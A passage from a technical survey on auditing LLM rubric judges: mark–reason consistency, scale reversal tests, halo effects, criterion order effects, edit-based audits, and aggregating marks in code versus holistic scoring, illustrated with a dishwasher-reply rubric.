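Which mistake is more common depends on the judge and the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding logs but permissive on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. A stricter prompt therefore doesn't always help. On coding logs, it raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.

Subjective items can produce large differences between judges and people. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of 24 explanations of software failures, three model judges passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, while people passed 58%. The judges and people agreed much more on items about causes and remedies.

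Very general items are risky too. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and HealthBench rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. On a general item about factual errors, the judge marked 93.4% of summaries as error-free. Some rubrics also had items for specific false or harmful claims, and the judge found at least one such claim in 28% of the summaries that had passed the general check. For each of those summaries, at least one of the two marks seems to be wrong. The general mark is more likely to be the mistake, because it requires the judge to check every statement. Item E in the dishwasher rubric, "contains a false statement", has the same weakness. An item about one likely error, such as blaming the heating element for a drainage problem, would be easier to mark but would miss every other error.

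A second judge will catch some of these mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs. If overlap means the share of items missed by at least one judge that were missed by both, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, so these judges shared more mistakes than chance would produce.

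Rao and Callison-Burch found a stronger pattern among the marks where Jev was most confident but wrong. The three language models repeated Jev's answer in 96% of these cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies made the same mistakes. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence on the items where all of them are sure, and an auditor who labels only disputed items will miss the errors they share.

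## Checking each mark against the judge's reason and the item's wording

An auditor doesn't need reference labels to check whether each mark matches the judge's reason. If the judge writes "No source is given" for item B of the dishwasher rubric and then marks it as met, a reader will notice the contradiction. The scoring program uses only the marks and weights, so it will return 12/12, and recomputing the total will give the same wrong score.

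Fault items can cause the same problem in reverse. A judge might write "The reply contains no false statement" for item E and mark it as met, meaning that the reply passed the check. The program would then deduct 4 points and return 5/12. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes worked examples in the judge's prompt to prevent this. For example, the judge must answer "false" to the item "Is overly verbose" if the response is concise.

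### Using a model to compare reasons with marks

Reading thousands of reasons by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, as an auditor. It receives the response, the item, the reason and the mark, and checks whether the reason supports the mark. It accepts a "met" mark only if the reason supports every required part of the item. It accepts a "not met" mark if the reason identifies at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient. It also rejects reasons that are too vague, so "The reply handles sources well" beside a "met" mark on item B could count as inconsistent, although it doesn't contradict the mark.

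The judge's marks came from reinforcement learning runs that used them as the reward. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on medical and science questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, making eight combinations of trained model, judge and subject. In each combination, they varied how the judge gave its marks.

Batched marking made Qwen2.5-3B's marks much less consistent with its reasons, but had mixed effects on GPT-OSS-20B. True-or-false marks were more consistent with their reasons than marks from 0 to 10 in seven of the eight settings. This comparison is less clear because the auditor followed different rules for the two kinds of mark. For numbers, it had to allow small differences in how a judge might score partial success.

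The auditor can make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues give no error rate for it. Because it sees the response, it might reject a reason for being false when it should only check whether the reason fits the mark. It also belongs to the same model family as one of the judges and was one of three models whose majority vote set the reference labels for mark accuracy. Even if the auditor is good, many of its flags can be wrong when contradictions are rare. If 5% of marks contradict their reasons, and the auditor misjudges 5% of those marks and 5% of the rest, it will flag 9.5% of all marks, and half of those flags will be mistaken.

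*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether automatic checks can find planted contradictions. The judges compare two responses, name a winner on each criterion and then choose an overall winner. The researchers reversed the overall verdict in 2,000 judgments and left the reasons unchanged. A score for whether the reasons support the verdict fell noticeably in 95.5% of cases. This is probably easier than checking most rubric records, because a program can compare the winners on each criterion directly with the overall verdict.

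The same check is poor at detecting false reasons. When the researchers replaced the evidence with invented details but kept the conclusions, the support score fell noticeably in only 19.5% of cases. A separate score for whether the evidence is true detected 90.5% of the cases with invented details but only 1.0% of those with reversed verdicts.

One of their examples concerns how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gives 6.62 hours, and response B gives about five minutes. A judge chose A, but it called B's answer "factually correct" and preferred A for its presentation and use of a standard value for the speed of light. The judgment got full marks for support, because the reasons favoured A, but only 0.232 out of 1 for truth.

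### Reasons written before and after the mark

Zhang and colleagues found that, in seven of the eight settings, marks agreed better with reasons the judge wrote after marking than with reasons it wrote before. One might expect the opposite, because a judge that writes its reason first can use it to choose the mark.

This may be because the judge writes its reason to fit the mark. After writing "met" for item B, it is likely to continue with an argument for "met", such as "The reply refers to expert advice". That reason might satisfy the auditor even if the reply cites nothing. If the judge had started with the reason, it might have written that the reply cites no source, and a careless "met" would then have visibly contradicted the reason. So a higher consistency rate can mean that errors in the record are harder to detect.

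A reason written after the mark can't have produced it, although a judge that uses hidden reasoning before answering may have worked out both in advance. An auditor could test whether the judge fits its reasons to its marks by replacing a mark with its opposite and checking whether the judge then writes a reason supporting it.

Shorter reasons could also explain the result, because the marking-first prompt asks for a "brief justification", and a shorter reason has less room for contradictions. The result could also be due to chance. Eight fair coin tosses produce seven or more heads 3.5% of the time, and these eight settings aren't independent, because they share judges and trained models.

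In five of the eight settings, judges were most accurate when they gave the mark before the reason, rather than giving the reason first or giving none. Marking first also made them more lenient than giving the reason first did. Models trained on the marks given first did best in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate reason can mislead a weaker judge if it writes the reason before choosing the mark. These results are consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that reasoning first improves accuracy, because they compared it with no written reasoning, not with a reason given afterwards.

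A developer who only needs a reward may therefore prefer that the judge give marks first. An auditor who wants to know why the judge gave a mark should give less weight to the higher consistency rate. Sun and colleagues likewise caution that their analyses of written reasons don't establish how the model reached its decision.

### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

A model that writes its verdict first can still give reasoning that disagrees with it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) studied a fact-checking system in which Qwen 3.5 9B reads a claim and up to eight passages. The model gives its verdict first, then rates each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, with a confidence level, and explains the decision.

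One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a passage stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model rated the passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its explanation that the claim was refuted, but its verdict was "supported".

A program then checked the reply. It accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model gave at least one passage the matching rating with a confidence of 0.6 or more. No passage here met that condition, so the program caught the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was still wrong.

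Pavlíček and colleagues found five such cases among 33 errors they examined closely. In all 33, the system had the complete reference evidence and the correct answer was "supported" or "refuted", but the final verdict was "not enough information". The model abstained in 15, and the program overrode its answer in the other 18, including these five. The five cases are 15% of the errors examined and 1.7% of the 293 claims in the test. Claude proposed the detailed error categories, and nobody validated them independently.

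The problem extends beyond one small model. In a separate test, ten judges read the same evidence for all 293 claims. The program overruled 114 of their verdicts, and in 27 of these, every passage the judge had rated with confidence pointed to the opposite verdict. These 27 cases came from eight of the ten judges and made up 0.9% of the 2,930 attempts. If a rubric judge contradicted itself at that rate on each mark independently, about 9% of ten-item records would contain at least one contradiction.

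One could repair such records by replacing the verdict with the one the passage ratings imply. This would have given the correct answer in all five of the original cases and in 19 of the 27 later ones. Among the later cases, it would have worked in all 14 from the three Qwen models but in only 5 of the 13 from the other judges. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to mark an item again, but it doesn't show whether the mark or the reason is wrong.

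The program could find these contradictions because the model recorded its passage ratings in a fixed format. Most rubric judges give their reasons as free text, which a person or another model has to interpret.

### Do marks follow the descriptions or the numbers?

Marks on a scale are harder to check against the judge's reasons. A reason such as "The next step is useful but vague" could support either a 3 or a 4, and a reader can tell which is right only from the written description of each level. This check assumes the judge uses those descriptions, and not just a general sense that high numbers are good.

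Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by turning the scale around. The descriptions stay the same, but the best one, normally attached to 5, now belongs to 1. To compare the two versions, the researchers convert each mark from the reversed scale back to the normal one:

$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s_{\text{rev}}$$

On a five-point scale, the converted mark is 6 minus the reversed mark. Suppose item C in the dishwasher rubric, "Gives a next step", used such a scale, and a judge gave the reply a 4. When the scale is reversed, a judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2, which converts back to 4. If it gives a 4 again, the converted mark is 2. If the program awarded points in equal steps, from 0 at level 1 to the item's full 2 points at level 5, the reply would get 0.5 points instead of 1.5.

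Judges also change their marks when nothing in the prompt has changed, so the researchers ran the normal version twice. Their measure is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of marks that were the same in the two normal runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share that were the same in a normal run and the converted reversed run. This repeat-run baseline matters because the judges repeated their own marks only 64% to 98% of the time, even with settings meant to minimize randomness.

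For example, the judges Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 gave the same mark after reversal at similar rates on the SummEval summaries, 80.8% and 81.9%. But Gemma repeated its normal marks 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%, so reversal lowered agreement by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma and only 4.2 for GPT-5.4.

The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The table gives the loss of agreement, $\Delta$, in percentage points:

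| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

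MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale and the others use a five-point scale, so its figures aren't comparable with the rest. Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations and stayed the same in one. In 30 of them, it fell by more than 2 points, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful loss. In 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval for the drop was entirely above zero.

The baseline comes from the normal scale, so some of the loss could arise because judges are less consistent on an unfamiliar scale. Kim and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval by running the reversed version twice as well. The model repeated 90.2% of its marks on the normal scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but only 65.0% matched between the two scales. Using the average of the two repeat rates as the baseline reduced the loss only from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

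Kim and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores don't reflect only the rubric's meaning. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had already found that judges' scores are sensitive to how a prompt presents the rubric and labels the scores. But the reversal test doesn't show that judges ignore the descriptions. People who use a normal scale correctly might also slip if 1 suddenly meant "excellent". The measure also counts any change as a full disagreement, whether the mark moves by one level or four.

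Another result from the same experiment suggests that judges mostly follow the descriptions. The researchers averaged each normal mark with its converted reversed mark. The averages agreed with human ratings better than a single normal run did in 13 of 14 comparisons. On the benchmarks with a known better response, averaging improved accuracy in 17 of 21. If a judge wrote the same number on both scales, every average on a five-point scale would be 3, and the averages would be useless for telling responses apart.

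These gains may come from running the judge twice, with the reversal adding little. When the researchers compared equal numbers of runs for the four open-weight judges, combining a normal run with a reversed run was never clearly better than both of the alternatives, two normal runs and two reversed runs.

Reversal usually had less effect on criteria that a judge can check against a text. On SummEval, six of the seven judges lost the least agreement on whether a summary is consistent with its source, and the most on coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, lost the most on consistency. The researchers offer this pattern only as a possibility, and on BiGGen-Bench, safety was among the most affected criteria even though its requirements are fairly explicit.

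Kim and colleagues tested only whole-number scales, but an auditor can run a similar test on true-or-false marks by rewording an item. If item E, "Contains a false statement", becomes "Contains no false statement", every reply should meet exactly one version. This avoids the problem with Bagaria and colleagues' reversed items, where a reply could correctly fail both versions. If the judge marks both versions as met, the auditor knows without reference labels that at least one mark is wrong.

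## Whether the marks are separate judgments or one overall impression

A judge that chooses its marks to fit an overall impression is a problem even when a program computes the score. If the judge finds the dishwasher reply decent and so withholds only the points for a source, the program will correctly compute 0.75 from the five marks, but that score will still reflect only the judge's first impression.

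When the marks reflect one overall impression, they are a poor guide to what is wrong with a reply. A developer who sees many replies lose points on item C might train the chatbot to give better next steps, when the judge lowered the marks because of tone. The total is also less reliable, because a mistake in the overall impression can affect all five marks, whereas mistakes in separate judgments can offset one another.

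Psychologists call this pull of an overall impression the halo effect. In 1920, Edward Thorndike described how raters who thought well of a person in general tended to rate each of that person's qualities highly. Rao and Callison-Burch cite his work to explain why their main experiment has language models mark one criterion at a time.

### Why correlated marks don't prove halo

A judge's marks will usually rise and fall together even when each one is correct, because good responses tend to be good in several ways, so this pattern alone doesn't show a halo effect.

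Suppose half of the replies to the dishwasher question come from a strong chatbot that meets item A 90% of the time and item C 90% of the time. The other half come from a weak one that meets each item 30% of the time. For each chatbot, meeting one item has no effect on meeting the other. Over all the replies, 60% meet A, 60% meet C and 45% meet both, so the correlation between the two items is

$$\frac{0.45 - 0.6^2}{0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.375$$

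A judge that never made a mistake would produce marks with this correlation.

Some items also depend on each other. If a reply identifies the wrong part as the cause, its next step will probably be wrong too. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics describes work showing that real rubrics contain such prerequisites, which a plain weighted sum doesn't account for.

The rank correlations above 0.93 between criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, described earlier, are therefore weak evidence of halo. Comparing LLM judges with people gives somewhat better evidence. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 rate summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most of the correlations between its ratings for different criteria were much higher than those between experts' ratings of the same summaries. Its ratings for one criterion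 sometimes agreed better with the experts' ratings for a different criterion than with their ratings for the same one, which is harder to explain if the model was judging the criterion in its prompt.

### Measuring what general quality doesn't explain

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 study of essay grading, tries to remove the effect of general quality before looking for halo. Twelve judges (six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and one Qwen model) scored 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. The Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which gives each essay five sub-scores from 0 to 200. The hypotheses and analyses were fixed before the data were collected.

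The analysis starts with a model from educational measurement that predicts each score:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that a judge gives level $k$ of the scale, and $P_{k-1}$ is the probability that it gives the level below. The prediction depends on the quality of the essay ($\theta_n$), the severity of the judge ($\alpha_j$), the difficulty of the sub-score ($\delta_d$), the run ($\rho_r$) and how hard it is to reach level $k$ ($\tau_k$).

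The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one, divided by the spread that the model expects. If the model predicts 120 for two of an essay's sub-scores and the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are positive. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals over the ten possible pairs of sub-scores:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d<d'} \operatorname{corr}(z_{jd}, z_{jd'})$$

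Here $z_{jd}$ stands for the residuals of judge $j$ on sub-score $d$. A high value means that when the judge scores an essay above expectation on one sub-score, it tends to do so on the others. Being harsh on every essay doesn't raise the value, because the model already accounts for the judge's severity.

The judges' raw correlations between sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but their residual halo was much lower on average, at 0.264. Residual halo ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite.

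A value of 0.264 may sound small, but it has a noticeable effect on a total. If the residuals on the five sub-scores are equally large, the typical residual of their sum is

$$\sqrt{5(1 + 4h)}$$

times as large as one of them. With no halo, this is 2.24. It rises to 3.21 at the average judge's 0.264 and to 3.85 at Nova 2 Lite's 0.49. The total therefore strays from its expected value 43% further than it would if the deviations were independent, or 72% further for Nova 2 Lite.

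Residual halo can also overstate or understate the effect. If one judge correctly rates an essay higher than the others do, its scores will be above expectation on every item, even if it judged each item separately. The estimate of essay quality comes mostly from the judges' scores, so an impression they all share is counted as quality and doesn't appear in the residuals.

### Do judges show more halo than people?

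The study first found that the judges' residual halo averaged 0.116 higher than the human raters', just over the planned threshold of 0.10. The human figure came from two sets of the English essays, each scored by two trained raters. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, for an overall average of 0.148.

This compared judges on Portuguese essays with people on English ones, under different scoring guides. The author therefore had 11 of the judges score the same two English sets on the same traits as the human raters, and calculated residual halo for everyone together:

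| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, with no judge showing more halo than the more affected human rater on either set. On set 8, only Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B fell between the two human raters.

The human raters' residual halo rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, although their scores hadn't changed. The likely reason is that the 11 judges outnumber the two people in the joint analysis, so each essay's estimated quality mostly reflects the judges' opinion. If a person likes an essay more than the judges do, all of that person's trait scores exceed the prediction, and the residuals correlate even if the person considered each trait separately. When the analysis includes only the two people, the estimate reflects their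 opinion and accounts for much of what their scores have in common.

The Portuguese essays fit this explanation. Their single set of human scores was compared with 12 judges and had a residual halo of 0.48, about as high as the worst judge's. The second comparison may therefore favour the judges because they were in the majority. A fairer comparison would include as many people as models.

*LLM Judges as Raters* treats the question as unresolved. It also notes that the author ran the second check only after seeing the first result, and might not have looked for a flaw if the first comparison had gone the other way.

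### What happens when each item has its own call

The evidence is better on how to reduce halo. The study's six cheapest judges scored 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each of the five sub-scores. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. This test wasn't part of the original plan.

When a judge writes all five scores in one reply, the first four can influence the fifth. Asking for each score in a separate call removes that influence. But the judge still reads the whole essay each time, so it can still form an overall impression, which may explain the remaining halo effect.

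Some of the drop could come from random variation. Scores sampled in separate calls vary independently, which lowers their correlation even if the judge's overall impression is as strong as before. Random variation would explain the whole drop only if the residual variance roughly doubled while the shared variance stayed the same. The judges also had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left no room for reasons, so the result may not hold for judges that explain each mark.

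### The order of the items

When a judge marks the whole list in one call, its marks can also depend on the order of the items. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The judges scored 96 stories on six criteria and 400 summaries on four, using a scale from 1 to 5 and giving no explanations. The researchers reordered the criteria so that each appeared equally often in every position, and kept the text being scored and the wording of the criteria the same.

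A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of six judges and ten criteria. For a typical criterion, the average score differed by 0.21 to 0.53 points between its best and worst positions, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries.

A shift of 0.80 is a fifth of the distance from 1 to 5. If the dishwasher judge scored item A on that scale and the program converted the levels evenly into 5 points, moving item A within the list could change its contribution by one point, or 1/12 of the final score. Most effects were smaller, and picking the best and worst positions after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the gaps.

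The experiment shows that a mark from a batched call depends on more than the item and the text. But an order effect isn't the same as halo. A judge might become stricter as it goes down the list while still assessing each item separately. A judge with complete halo might give every item the same score in any order, and so show no order effect.

Shuffling the criteria and averaging the results reduces the problem. Xu and colleagues compared this with the same number of runs in a fixed order. Shuffling clearly improved agreement with human ratings in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and improved it very little in several others. For GPT-OSS-20B on stories, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

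### Less halo doesn't have to mean better agreement

If halo makes marks worse, marking each item separately should make them agree more with human marks. Pan and colleagues found a large gain of this kind in RubricEval, but two newer comparisons mostly don't show one.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, one annotator chose the better response, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, did the same, either with one call for all five criteria or with a separate call for each.

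When the judges gave no written reasons, scoring each criterion in a separate call lowered their average macro-F1 by only 0.2 points. When they gave reasons, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all 12 judges did worse. The judges wrote an average of about 65 words per criterion in separate calls, compared with 33 when the criteria shared a call, and the longer reasons supported the human choice less often. Perhaps a judge that has to write at length about a single criterion finds differences that the annotator thought too small to matter.

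Mikhailov and colleagues didn't measure halo, and their labels aren't ideal for detecting it. The same annotator judged all five criteria for a pair in one sitting, so the labels may contain halo too. A judge that marks all the criteria together could then agree with the labels better because it makes the same mistake. The annotators favoured different responses on different specific criteria in only 10.2% of the pairs, so there are few cases where an overall preference would clearly lead a judge to pick the wrong response on a criterion.

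The annotators saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of the pairs, but most judges chose a safer response far more often than the annotators did. On the Yoruba pairs, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models almost always chose one and agreed with the annotators only 6% of the time. This could happen if the judges' general preferences affected their safety verdicts, but also if the judges simply tended to avoid ties.

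The other comparison comes from the study in which Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev against language-model judges. Besides marking items one at a time, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also marked whole rubrics in one call. There were nine sets of responses with human labels, including chemistry answers, learner essays and chatbot replies, which makes 27 comparisons between the two methods:

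| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Whole-rubric marking clearly more accurate | 2 |
| Separate marking clearly more accurate | 2 |
| Accuracy within 5 points either way | 16 |
| Inconclusive | 7 |

Whole-rubric marking produced clear gains only on the learner essays, where Luna improved by 5.9 points and Gemini by 6.1. The losses were 5.3 points for Luna on answers to everyday questions and 4.5 for Gemini on assistant replies. Only the essay gains remained significant after the researchers corrected for making 27 comparisons.

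The marks changed more than these accuracy figures did. Switching between the two methods changed 24.3% of Luna's marks, 22.6% of DeepSeek's and 11.6% of Gemini's. On a sample of the responses, rerunning the same whole-rubric requests changed 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of marks, respectively. On that sample, switching methods changed about 10 percentage points more marks than a rerun did for Luna and DeepSeek, and 3.5 more for Gemini. The method therefore affects some marks, but switching introduces about as many errors as it corrects.

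Luna's results on the essays may reflect a halo effect. When it marked one trait at a time, it matched the human level on cohesion 44.6% of the time, on syntax 13.2%, on vocabulary 12.0% and on phraseology 7.8%. When it was given the whole rubric, cohesion fell to 32.6%, while syntax rose to 30.6%, vocabulary to 26.0% and phraseology to 19.4%. The four accuracies became more alike, as one would expect if the marks had moved towards a common level. Luna had been scoring the essays much too low, so moving the other marks towards its cohesion marks could have made them more accurate. The published accuracies can't confirm this, because marks can become equally accurate without becoming more similar.

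Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors cluster in the same few replies, as they tended to in Zhu's test. Separate calls could therefore halve halo without changing the marks' average accuracy, so the essay study and these two comparisons don't conflict.

Marking items separately costs more, but the cost rises less than the number of requests. Rao and Callison-Burch sent 4.9 times as many requests and paid 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek.

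### A test: change one thing in the reply

An auditor can look for halo directly by editing the response so that only one item's mark should change, then counting how many other marks also change. Unlike the earlier tests that edited the judge's marks, this one edits the response.

Suppose the dishwasher reply reads, "The filter is probably clogged, so the water can't reach the pump. Lift the filter out and rinse it." The judge marks A, C and D as met and B and E as not met. The auditor deletes the second sentence, which removes the next step. The reply still names the cause, has no source, is short and contains nothing false, so only C should change to "not met", and the score should fall from 9/12 to 7/12.

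| What changes after the deletion | Score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| C only | 7/12 | The marks respond to separate things |
| C and A | 2/12 | The judge no longer credits a cause that is still there |
| C and E | 3/12 | The judge now reports a false statement that isn't there |
| Nothing | 9/12 | The mark for C didn't depend on the next step |

A single reply is weak evidence, because marks also change by chance. The auditor should delete the next step from a few hundred replies and, as a baseline, have the judge mark the original replies a second time. With 200 replies, there are 800 marks on the four other items. If 56 of them (7%) change in the second marking of the originals and 120 (15%) change after the deletion, the deletion accounts for about 64 unwarranted changes, or roughly one for every three replies.

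Hu and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, each meant to damage one quality, and had 40 people check a sample to see which criteria each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and edited texts on 11 criteria, considering one criterion at a time. The table shows the average number of points it took off for four of the edits:

| Edit | Intended criterion | Unrelated criterion |
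|---|---|---|
| Contradict the source | 3.68 (non-contradiction) | 2.80 (fluency) |
| Misspell words | 3.65 (grammaticality) | 1.22 (non-contradiction) |
| Add unsupported details | 2.17 (non-hallucination) | 0.27 (fluency) |
| Delete a sentence | 0.11 (informativeness) | 0.05 (fluency) |

When a summary got a fact wrong, GPT-3.5 lowered its fluency score almost as much as its score for contradictions, although a factual error doesn't necessarily make writing less fluent. The model scored each criterion in a separate reply, so it couldn't have copied one score from the other. GPT-4 was better at adjusting the intended scores but even worse at leaving unrelated ones unchanged. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Both models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of how today's judges would do.

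The last row shows why an auditor needs more than one kind of edit. Deleting a sentence barely changed any score, even the one it should have lowered. A deletion that doesn't change the judge's overall impression can't reveal halo. For the dishwasher reply, the auditor could also insert a glaring false statement, which should change only item E, and check whether the judge still credits the next step.

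Tests should also count how often marks change when they should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point about judges in general in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A judge that always gives the same verdict passes every test in which the verdict should stay the same. They therefore report both how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter and how often it changes its verdict after one that should. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, and had people decide which edits should matter. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones.

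In the dishwasher test, the auditor would report how often C changes and how often the other four marks change. If C changes in only 30% of the replies, stability in the other four marks is not evidence of careful judgment.

The edit must affect only the item it targets. If the reply says "rinse the filter" without ever naming the clogged filter, deleting that sentence also removes the cause, and the judge is right to change its mark on item A. If the reply is 205 words long, the deletion could bring it under the limit and change the mark on item D. A person should read a sample of the edited replies before anyone concludes that the judge is at fault.

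A worse impression can't lower item B, which is already "not met" in this reply. The auditor can also reverse the test by adding a next step to replies that lack one and checking whether the judge starts reporting sources that aren't there.

Running the test with both batched and separate marking helps show where the extra changes come from. Suppose the deletion causes 64 extra changes when the judge marks all five items in one call and 20 when it marks each item in a separate call. The judge can't see its other marks in separate calls, so those 20 changes can't come from them and probably come from its impression of the reply. The other 44 come from marking the items together, and the developer can avoid them by paying for separate calls.

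## Adding the marks in code or letting the judge set the score

Suppose a chatbot answers the dishwasher question with "The manufacturer's manual says to switch the machine off and call a technician." The reply cites a source, gives a next step, is short and says nothing false, but it doesn't explain why the machine isn't draining. The judge marks every item correctly, and only item A counts against the reply. A program then computes 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points out of 12, or 0.58.

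A second reply names the clogged filter and explains how to clean it, but it runs to 300 words and cites nothing. It earns 5 + 2 = 7 points, so it also scores 0.58, although most people with a flooded dishwasher would prefer it. A judge that sets the score itself could give the first reply 3 out of 10 and the second 8, because it can give less weight to a next step when the reply doesn't answer the question. It could also give both a 6, and a reader couldn't tell why from the marks.

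Teachers have a similar choice. Rao and Callison-Burch explain that a grader gives one overall score with a holistic rubric, but scores each criterion independently with an analytic rubric.

When code adds the marks, the same marks always give the same score, although rerunning the judge may change the marks. Code also avoids the addition errors that some early judges made, and a developer who changes a weight can work out exactly how the scores will change. If item A were worth 10 points instead of 5, the first reply would fall to 7/17 (0.41) and the second would rise to 12/17 (0.71).

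A model that writes the score itself may not follow changes to the mark scheme precisely. *EDIT* (2026) tested this by changing mark schemes in ways that had a known effect on the correct score, then dividing the change in the model's score by the correct change. A ratio of 1 means the model followed the new rule exactly. When the total number of points was rescaled, the ratio differed from 1 by at least 0.5 on average for every grader tested. Passing the marks to an external tool, as Somov and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

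Adding up itemized judgments predates current rubric judges. In *TIGERScore* (2023), an early metric designed to explain its scores, a model lists each mistake in a text with a penalty, and the penalties add up to the score. A text with penalties of 4 and 1 gets −5.

### Code can do more than add

A program can take interactions into account if the developer writes them down. KWBench does this with its mandatory items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a softer rule that sorts the items into groups and gives credit for a group only if the response satisfies all of it:

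$$\tilde{s}_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \tilde{s}_k}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is a group of items, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response satisfies item $i$ or, when the item describes a fault, avoids that fault. The group's weight, $\tilde{w}_k$, is the sum of the absolute values of its items' weights.

For the dishwasher rubric, a developer might put the cause, the next step and the false statement in one group, worth 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 points, and the source and the word limit in another, worth 5:

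| Reply | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the cause, otherwise right | 7/12 = 0.58 | 5/16 = 0.31 |
| Gives the cause and next step, but is too long and has no source | 7/12 = 0.58 | 11/16 = 0.69 |
| Lacks only a source | 9/12 = 0.75 | 11/16 = 0.69 |

The grouping separates the first two replies but gives the last two the same score, because a reply without a source no longer gets credit for being short. A different grouping would have different side effects.

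Even a plain sum needs rules for unusual cases. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework lets the judge abstain on an item, so the developer has to decide how to score an abstention.

A judge that sets the score can also account for problems that nobody foresaw. If a reply tells the user to reach into the pump while the machine is running, the program can't deduct anything because no item in the rubric covers the danger. The judge can, but a reader will know why the score is lower only if the judge explains the deduction.

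### What happens when a model trains on each kind of score

Gunjal and colleagues compared explicit aggregation (adding the marks in code) with implicit aggregation (one overall rating from the judge) as training rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with its own model-written rubric, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For explicit aggregation, they set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

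Implicit aggregation, which did best overall, improved on a judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums give more control and are easier to interpret, but "can be brittle". They leave the choice to developers.

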